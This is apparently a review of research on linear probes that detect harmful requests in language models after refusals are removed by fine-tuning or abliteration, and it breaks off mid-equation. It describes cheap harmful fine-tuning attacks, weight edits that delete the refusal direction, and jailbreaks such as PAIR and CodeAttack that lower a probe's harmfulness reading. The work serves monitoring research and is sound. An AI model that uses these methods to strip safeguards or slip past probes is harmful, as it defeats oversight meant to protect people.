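# Linear probes for harmfulness in language models whose refusals were fine-tuned away

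## Refusals, fine-tuning and linear probes

A linear probe for harmfulness is a linear classifier that predicts whether a request to a language model is harmful, using only the model's internal activations as it processes the request. Researchers build such probes mostly for chat models, which developers have trained to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on a few dozen more examples can undo this refusal training, leaving a model that answers nearly any harmful request. A probe that still worked on the altered model could flag harmful requests that the model no longer refuses. Its success would also be evidence about what refusal training changes in a model.

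### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text. Developers turn it into a chat model through several more stages of training. The openly published Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises, has three. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict example responses to prompts, token by token. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and the training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems.

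Models learn to refuse from training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one of its safety datasets supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples and 2,203 of the preference pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive training stages on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. In this model, SFT made most of the difference, cutting unsafe answers from 39.0% of requests in the base model to 3.0%. DPO raised the rate somewhat, and the finished chat model gave unsafe answers to 3.9%.

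Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests. They suspect that these models had been through partial safety training.

A model that refuses every alarming prompt is safe but not very useful, so newer training sets also include harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) make these from templates. They cut the dangerous phrases out of a harmful prompt, then fill the gaps once with harmful terms and once with innocent ones. They also tested eight open chat models, which complied with between 0% and 13% of 200 plain English harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B complied with none, but it refused 31.8% of the matched harmless prompts across 60 languages. That refusal rate may be too high,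 since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Harmful fine-tuning uses harmful requests with compliant answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the early demonstration that most later work cites. Each of their training examples consists of a system prompt sᵢ, a user request uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ, and training looks for the change Δθ in the model's weights θ that minimises

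Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

This is the ordinary SFT objective. Only the content of the answers has changed.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for under $0.20, and its attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. This rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, and they counted only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score on a five-point scale. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five weight updates, and to about 80% with fifty or a hundred. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised harmful answers.

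Many later studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A. For a square matrix of width 4,096, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran such attacks at rank 16 on six chat models, with doses from 5 to 100 and a loss computed only on the response tokens. At a dose of 100, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused no harmful requests, down from 92–96%, and none of the other five models refused more than 6%.

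Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not reliably give the attack success rate. Lee and colleagues scored about 91,000 responses separately for refusals and unsafe content. The two scores conflicted on about a tenth of the responses, nearly always because a response was harmless but contained no recognisable refusal.

Nothing since 2023 has closed this gap in open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine attacks on 21 such models, tuning the settings of each attack and discarding any result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model, including five that researchers had hardened against tampering, had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought even a model as large as Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

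Benign fine-tuning, on ordinary data with no harmful content, can unintentionally have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 Alpaca examples but a higher learning rate, smaller batches and five passes. When all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could change, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same run cut its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it did more damage than a careful product update would. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA on grade-school maths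 problems also weakened refusals substantially in two models, though less than harmful data did.

### What a compliant answer leaves open

A model that now fulfils a request it used to refuse may have lost its recognition of harm, or it may have kept that recognition and stopped acting on it. Both changes would produce the same text. "Recognition" here means only that the model's internal activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from refusal rates alone whether that difference is still there.

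Guo and colleagues argue for the second account, at least for benign fine-tuning. They think a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, safety training then connects those representations to refusal, and fine-tuning damages the connection. Some of their evidence is behavioural. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. In a Llama variant with extra refusal training, starting each answer with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. They infer that the model must still have the knowledge behind its refusals, since so little restores them.

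That inference is weaker than it looks because the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score zero. An answer that opens with an apology is also likely to continue as a refusal, whatever the question. General knowledge scores stayed broadly stable during the repair, but they do not measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

Orgad and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that the ability to recognise harm can be separated from the ability to produce it. They set to zero roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, chosen for their contribution to harmful answers. The model largely lost the ability to write such answers but could still identify harmful requests and explain their dangers. This is the reverse of the fine-tuned case, in which the model readily gives harmful answers. The result makes the second account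 plausible, but one has to look at the activations to find out whether fine-tuning works that way.

### Layers, the residual stream and token positions

Chat models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in this case, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from layer l to layer l + 1, for the token at position i, as

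x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(x₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾).

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The vector at position i can therefore reflect only the tokens up to and including i, so a probe applied in the middle of a request cannot use the rest of it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, which begins the refusal or answer.

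The final position usually comes after the request, because chat models receive their input inside a chat template. The template consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the user's turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The tokens after the request are called post-instruction tokens. They have no content of their own, but their vectors can contain information from everything before them, and Arditi and colleagues read activations there to see how a model prepares its response.

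Chat templates complicate comparisons between a chat model and its base. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training on the template's special markers before SFT made the base model emit them in its output. Its score on a maths test fell from 49.43 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. The markers were therefore added only during SFT, and a base model trained this way has not been trained on the template that its chat version relies on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) avoids the problem by giving every model the request without a template and averaging the residual stream over the request's last eight tokens.

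### Two kinds of linear probe

Fix a layer and a position, and let x be the residual-stream vector there. A linear probe gives the request a score

s = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The higher the score, the more harmful the request according to the probe.

The logistic probe converts the score s into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training on labelled prompts adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, some boundary can nearly always separate a few hundred prompts, and it often reflects chance differences between them. For the same reason, a probe should be evaluated only on prompts outside its training set.

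The mean-difference probe needs no fitting. Its weight vector is proportional to the average activation over the harmful prompts minus the average over the harmless ones:

w ∝ μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

The difference between the two classes' average activations points along the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction stops a model refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added. To find it, Arditi and colleagues compute the same kind of difference at every layer and post-instruction position, then keep the vector that best switches refusals off and on. The mean-difference probe doesn't account for how the activations scatter around their averages. A logistic probe can use that scatter and often separates the classes better, but it can also fit quirks of the data more easily.

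Both probes measure only the component of x along w. As Tsatsos points out, fine-tuning can move activations far in directions perpendicular to w without changing the score. A good score from either probe shows that information is present at one place in the network, but not that the model uses it.

### Common prompt sets

Probe studies draw on a small stock of public prompt sets, and the same few names recur.

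- AdvBench is a collection of plainly harmful instructions. Lee and colleagues measure refusals on it, and Arditi and colleagues take part of their harmful class from it.
- Alpaca consists of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", with answers. It serves both as a harmless class for probes and as training data for benign fine-tuning.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share their alarming words: "How can I kill a Python process?" stands against "How can I kill a person?"
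- PKU-SafeRLHF contains harmful prompts with responses. Lee and colleagues train on its compliant answers to remove refusals, while Guo and colleagues give its prompts new answers that decline, in order to strengthen them.

The choice matters, since a classifier that counts words can separate some harmful sets from some harmless ones without any access to a model.

### Measuring a probe

The probe flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

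The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers) summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

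A deployed monitor has to keep false alarms rare, so some studies also report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This is the share of harmful prompts caught when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. A probe can have a high AUROC and still do badly on this measure. Suppose that 5% of the harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 95% score below every one. The AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold that flags only 1% of the harmless prompts catches no harmful ones. The measure is also noisier than AUROC. On the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, 1% is two or three prompts, so a couple of odd cases can shift the result.

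### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers can probe a fine-tuned model in two ways. A frozen probe is trained on the original model's activations, then applied with w and b unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations at the same layer and position. A retrained probe is trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. Tsatsos treats the retrained probe's performance as an upper bound for the frozen probe's.

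A probe trained before fine-tuning and then frozen can show whether the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests still separates them afterwards. Retraining the probe on the fine-tuned model can show whether any direction at the chosen layer and position separates them, including one that did not do so before.

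## Harmfulness and refusal at different token positions

An unmodified chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two on this model may be detecting either harm or an upcoming refusal. The difference matters after harmful fine-tuning, because a probe that detects refusals should fail once the model stops refusing.

The refusal direction has the same ambiguity. Arditi and colleagues compute it by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, but it controls refusal. Other researchers have often assumed that it represents harmfulness and used similarity to it as a harm detector. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and concluded that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, each most clearly at a different token position.

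### Four kinds of prompt at two positions

Zhao and colleagues compare the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt. Only template markers lie between the two. The instruction is complete by the first of these tokens, so the activations at either can reflect all of it.

They chose these positions after noticing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. They inferred that refusals sometimes form at those tokens. But removing the template could also weaken refusals simply by making the prompt unlike those in chat training.

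The clustering test starts from two reference groups: harmful instructions that the model refuses, and harmless instructions that it accepts. Let c_RH and c_AH be the centres of these groups at some layer and position. A new prompt with activation x can then receive the score

s = cos(x, c_RH) − cos(x, c_AH),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive score means that x lies closer to the refused harmful group. The sign of s is also the sign of

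x · (c_RH/|c_RH| − c_AH/|c_AH|),

so sorting prompts in this way amounts to using a linear probe with no constant term. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as the model's "belief" about harmfulness at the last instruction token, and about refusal at the last prompt token. The word means only that the activation lies nearer to one group than to the other.

The reference groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them cannot show which of the two a token position encodes. The test therefore also needs harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless instructions that it refuses. None of these prompts use jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals).

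Zhao and colleagues found that representations at the last instruction token tended to group by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Accepted harmful instructions tended to lie closer to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions closer to accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, the representations grouped by the model's response instead, with accepted harmful instructions closer to accepted harmless ones and refused harmless instructions closer to refused harmful ones.

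The result depends quite closely on token position. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at every template token after the instruction and at the three tokens before them, averaging over the middle layers. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mismatched prompt fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. A probe that reads the final token of the prompt, or averages over several tokens, may therefore pick up a different mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

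Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own interpretation of the last prompt token. Prompts might still cluster by harmfulness there if the model misclassifies the mismatched ones. A model that misclassified a harmful request as harmless would accept it, and the request would cluster with the harmless ones. The clustering test alone cannot rule this out.

The mismatched prompts are also unusual because chat models comply with few plainly harmful requests, and the ones they do comply with are probably milder or more ambiguous than the rest. That would make them less likely to group with other harmful requests, so if anything, the result at the last instruction token is more convincing.

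### The reply inversion task

A probe can score well on information that the model does not use, so researchers test for use by steering the model. They add a multiple of a chosen vector v to the residual stream during a run, replacing x with x + αv. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so any change in the answer is caused by the added vector.

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and found that adding it made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless instructions. Adding the refusal direction, taken from the last prompt token, had the same effect. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the models' behavior, but this experiment cannot rule out that it is a second refusal direction.

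The reply inversion task distinguishes between the two possibilities by making "yes" the right answer for a harmful request. After reading a request, such as one to make a cake, the model must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" typically opens a compliant answer, while "No" expresses refusal. A vector that only promotes refusing words should therefore push the model towards "No", while one that makes the request register as harmful should push it towards "Certainly".

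Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer with harmfulness steering | Answer with the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering with the harmfulness vector gives the clearer evidence. The vector that made models refuse ordinary harmless requests makes them say "Certainly" here, which a vector that only promoted refusal wording would not do. Subtracting it has the opposite effect on a harmful request. The vector evidently changes how the model classifies the request, and its effect on refusal follows from that.

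The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues say that steering along it leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. In the cake example, "No" is both the correct answer and a refusal word, so an unchanged answer cannot show that the judgement is unchanged. In the bomb example, the answer changes from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally is a change of judgement. Their explanation is that the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal, which fits both results. But if so, the answer under refusal steering no longer measures the model's judgement. The task therefore supports their claim about the harmfulness direction better than their claim about the refusal direction.

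A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked what counts as a refusal in the reply inversion task. In the earlier steering experiment, the refusal rate was the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry", but in this task it seemed to be the share of "No" answers. The reader pointed out that a model that answers "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. On that view, the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusing.

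The authors confirmed that the refusal rate in this task is the rate of "No" answers, because the prompt allows only two replies, "Certainly" and "No". They said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal, either an apology or a "No" depending on the context. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only the words for it. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between the two replies, the authors said that the model may ignore the question and decline, or may still answer with something like "No".

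### How far apart the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. On its own, this is weak evidence that the two are separate concepts, because the directions come from different tokens and a model could represent the same information differently at each. The steering results are stronger evidence because steering along each direction affects the model's answer differently.

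The angle also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions at the same two positions, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, and the separation appeared in all five model families they examined. A probe in the middle layers may therefore pick up a good deal of refusal even at the last instruction token.

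Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction can vary across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A probe trained on requests about weapons may therefore transfer imperfectly to requests about fraud. They suggest that this difference could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area often weakens its safety in others. Fine-tuning may mostly alter the shared refusal representation and leave the more specific representations of harm intact. They leave this hypothesis for later work.

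### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the clustering test into a detector called Latent Guard. It uses the model's own activations to classify an instruction as harmful or harmless, so it needs no separate classifier model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. The test cases included successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request), persuasion or prompt templates.

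Latent Guard roughly matched or outperformed Llama Guard. Its largest advantage was on persuasion prompts, all of which were harmful. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard caught 17.8%. Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. This matters for a monitor because a detector that copied the model's refusals would misclassify all of those prompts.

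Across the jailbreaks, the refusal reading at the last prompt token was low, but the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token stayed high for some of them. This fits the idea that a model can comply while its activations still represent the request as harmful.

Chua and colleagues show that other jailbreaks do suppress the harmfulness reading. They measured successful attacks of three types at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

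- DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, lowered the refusal reading and left the harmfulness reading high.
- PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered the harmfulness reading but left the refusal reading high.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both, so that its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

A detector at the last instruction token would probably miss many PAIR and CodeAttack prompts. Some of the signal returns once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues extracted a second pair of directions from the response tokens, then measured each type of answer at the token where its reading peaked. DAN and PAIR answers grouped with other harmful answers. CodeAttack answers also differed from harmless ones, but less strongly.

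The PAIR attacks succeeded even though the refusal reading at the last prompt token was high, so that reading does not always predict whether the model will refuse.

### The effect of harmful fine-tuning

Jailbreaks leave the weights unchanged, and Chua and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study. Zhao and colleagues, however, fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and report that this had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness reading. They describe Latent Guard as robust to such attacks. They write at one point in their LessWrong post that the fine-tuned model still views harmful instructions as "harmless", but this is evidently a slip for "harmful", since it contradicts the surrounding text and the paper's abstract.

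The finding supports the view that fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The strength of this evidence depends on details missing from the abstract: the fine-tuning data, the detector's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and whether the reference groups came from the original model or the fine-tuned one.

Latent Guard acted as a frozen probe if its groups came from the original model, and its success would then mean that a monitor built before fine-tuning could still be used afterward. If the researchers recomputed the groups on the fine-tuned model, it acted as a retrained probe, and an existing monitor might still need refitting. Recomputing them would also be difficult because the fine-tuned model accepts nearly everything, leaving few refused harmful instructions to form a group. The researchers would have to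 use instructions that the original model refused, or group the prompts by harmfulness alone.

A direction computed from the original model does not necessarily stay valid when the weights change. Chua and colleagues use both the harmfulness and refusal directions in their LoRA training method, and they recompute them at intervals because the original model's directions gradually stop matching the new activations. Their method deliberately reshapes these activations, so an ordinary harmful fine-tune may cause less drift.

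Zhao and colleagues go further on their project page than in the abstract, reporting that fine-tuning had minimal impact on the readings of both harmfulness and refusal, even though the models' behaviour reversed. This is surprising because the reading at the last prompt token tracked the model's response in the clustering test. If that reading hardly moves when the model switches from refusing to complying, it no longer tracks the response.

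One possible explanation is that fine-tuning acts later, on the step that turns an internal refusal signal into the words of the answer. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) describes refusal as a sequence of three steps. The model first recognises harmful features and turns them into refusal signals, then converts those signals into opening words such as "Sorry", and finally completes the refusal. Damage to the second step would leave the signals in place, but the model would still comply.

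Zhao and colleagues raised the other explanation themselves, as an objection. If the last prompt token also encodes harmfulness, and the original model had merely misjudged the mismatched prompts, then fine-tuning could reverse the model's behaviour without changing the reading at that token. The reply inversion task counts against this, since steering with the two directions has different effects. But it tests the effect of adding a vector to the activations, which is not quite the same as testing what the activations at that token normally represent.

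## Probes retrained after refusal is gone

The least demanding test of a fine-tuned model is to train a new probe on its activations. If the probe fails, that is good evidence that the activations at the chosen layer and position no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests, at least linearly. Success is weaker evidence, because training can fit the new probe to whatever fine-tuning changed.

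### Harmful fine-tuning

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B using LoRA at rank 16, with 600 weight updates over 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then trained a separate logistic probe for each layer of the original and fine-tuned models, at the final token of the prompt. They trained and scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation on 300 harmful and 300 benign requests from CySecBench, a set of cybersecurity prompts that did not overlap with the fine-tuning data.

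Across the layers, the probes' AUROC was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, and in the late layers it stayed above 0.97 in all three models. But the attack success rate on 198 cybersecurity requests from the benchmark HarmBench rose from 8.1% to 98.5% in the Qwen model, from 25.3% to 97.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.8% to 97.5% in Llama-3.2-3B. The models also became much less likely to open with a refusal.

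These rates are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who counted only the worst score on a five-point scale. Tian and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more, which includes answers that engage with a request without clearly severe harm. The two Llama models also often failed to refuse requests for malicious code before fine-tuning, complying with 73% and 82% of requests on another benchmark, RMCBench.

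Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last prompt token cluster by the model's response. If these activations encoded only the response, a new probe trained on them should fail once the model answers both harmful and harmless requests. The new probe works, which suggests that the activations also encode information about the request itself.

The fine-tuned models had not stopped refusing altogether, though. Llama-3.1-8B fully refused 62.7% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 6.8%, and Llama-3.2-3B refused 75.9%, up from 7.6%. If they also refused many of the benign CySecBench requests, a new probe could distinguish these from the harmful ones by detecting the refusals. The two models' scores on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 37.2% to about 31%, so they can't have been refusing most benign requests for code. But cybersecurity questions sound more dangerous, so the models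 may have refused more of them.

Tian and colleagues caution that they trained the probes separately on each model, so the result shows that harmfulness remains linearly decodable but not that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

Another of their measurements partly supports this caveat. They computed the harmfulness direction before and after fine-tuning in five models, using 48 harmful and 48 benign requests. The direction rotated by 54° on average, by 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. Noise from the small sample probably explains little of this, since the same measurement averaged only 20° in models fine-tuned on the same harmful data with a defence that preserves refusals. The retrained probes may therefore rely on quite different directions from the original ones, although Lee and colleagues found that frozen probes often still rank requests well after such fine-tuning.

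### A measure of separation that does fall

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included a share of harmful examples, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a prompt, and computed

S = |μ_harmful − μ_harmless| / (average distance of a prompt from its own class's mean).

S fell substantially across most layers after fine-tuning, and fell further when the data contained more harmful examples. Tan and colleagues conjecture that models become unsafe because the two classes lose their separation.

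The two findings are compatible because the denominator of S includes scatter in every direction, while AUROC depends only on scatter along the probe's weight vector w. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates and vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A typical prompt then lies about √4,096 = 64 units from its class mean. If fine-tuning doubled the scatter in every direction except w, that distance would rise to about 128 and S would halve. The scores along w, and so the AUROC, would not change.

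A fall in S could also come from the class means moving closer together, which would make a probe less accurate, and the two cases cannot be told apart from S alone. Tian and colleagues' results at least show that a linear probe can still separate the classes well when a model has become almost fully compliant.

Tan and colleagues also decoded text directly from intermediate layers and found far fewer refusals in it after fine-tuning. They treat this as a second measure of separation between harmful and harmless requests. But it measures whether activations lead to refusing words, which should happen less in any model that has stopped refusing.

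*DataShield* (2026) reports that after benign fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in a projection of their activations onto a few dimensions. It attributes the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply. A visible gap in such a projection is less precise evidence than a probe's score on unseen prompts, but it also suggests that the model still represents harmfulness.

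### Abliterated models

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it is hard to say what it has removed. Abliteration is a more controlled comparison. It deletes the refusal direction from a chat model by editing the weights, without any training examples. Let r be a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction. Every weight matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r rᵀW.

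The second term is the part of W's output along r. After the edit, these matrices can no longer write along r, so a probe trained on the edited model can use only the remaining directions to detect harmfulness.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of four small models, using abliterated versions that others had already published. For each of the 12 models, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then chose the layer using another 50 of each. The evaluation used new prompts from these two sets and three sets not used for fitting: HarmBench, JailbreakBench (another collection of harmful requests) and the safe half of XSTest.

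The main experiments used plain text because base models have no chat template. Llorente-Saguer pooled the activations by taking the largest value of each residual stream coordinate across all tokens of the prompt. He first removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because AdvBench requests end in a full stop and most Alpaca instructions do not. This difference alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

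The best-performing probe aimed at AUROC directly. AUROC is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps as prompts swap order. Llorente-Saguer replaced it with a smooth approximation, the average over all harmful–harmless pairs of

σ(w · (x_harmful − x_harmless)),

where σ is the logistic function. Starting from the mean-difference direction, the procedure adjusts w to increase this average. Across the 12 models, the resulting probes had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain mean-difference probes reached 0.975 and 70.6%.

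Abliteration made little difference to the AUROC of the optimised probes:

| Model | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, abliterated | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives, instruction-tuned | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
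| Gemma-3-1B | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Llorente-Saguer puts the difference at no more than 0.003, which holds for the average over the four families but not for Qwen2.5, where the difference is 0.007, or 0.014 with the mean-difference probe. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell in three of the four families, by almost 12 percentage points in Qwen2.5. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so these drops may be due to chance. Still, the claim of no loss is better supported for the overall ranking of prompts than for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

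These are very small models by current standards. Llorente-Saguer repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 for every version.

Other studies of abliterated models found similar results, though each tested something slightly different. Llorente-Saguer's earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), used a detector that needs no harmful examples and measures how far a prompt's activations point away from those of typical harmless prompts. Its AUROC on two abliterated Qwen models was within 0.002 and 0.005 of its AUROC on their chat versions. In the later study, a detector of the same type had an AUROC of only 0.661 on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and 0.679 on the abliterated one. The detector's performance evidently depends a lot on the set-up, but abliteration changed it little in either study.

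*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes on the activations of an abliterated Llama 3 8B to train the model to be harmless. After this training, freshly trained probes could detect harmfulness about as well as before.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from Olmo 3. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while a linear probe for moral content remained 100% accurate. This is weaker support because the probe was not built to detect harmful requests, and the model refused only a quarter of the prompts to begin with.

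### Moving a direction between versions of a model

Llorente-Saguer also fitted the mean-difference direction on one version of a model and used it to score prompts in another. The table shows how well the base model's direction worked in the instruction-tuned model, with the result for the instruction-tuned model's own direction in brackets. All the directions come from the layer that worked best in the base model.

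| Family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (0.975) | 59.7% (64.3%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (0.987) | 81.5% (82.1%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (0.988) | 75.4% (82.7%) |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 (0.979) | 17.5% (75.1%) |

In three model families, the base direction's AUROC fell by at most 0.010. Tsatsos found that base-trained probes in other models also kept about the same AUROC, although later training had rotated the direction by up to 35°. But in Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73° and the true-positive rate collapsed, because the old direction ranked too many harmless prompts alongside the harmful ones. An outdated threshold can't explain the drop, since the measure sets a new threshold for each direction and model.

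Removing refusal had a much smaller effect. The instruction-tuned direction lost no more than 0.003 in AUROC when applied to the abliterated model, even in Gemma-3, where the two directions were 26° apart. So the large change in Gemma-3 came from the training that turned a base model into a chat model. Llorente-Saguer does not establish why this family differs from the others.

The angle between two directions does not by itself determine how well one can replace the other. In Llama-3.2, the instruction-tuned and abliterated directions were 42° apart, yet the transfer was nearly perfect. If w is the new model's own direction and w′ the old one, both of length 1 and at an angle θ, then

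w′·x = cos θ (w·x) + sin θ (u·x),

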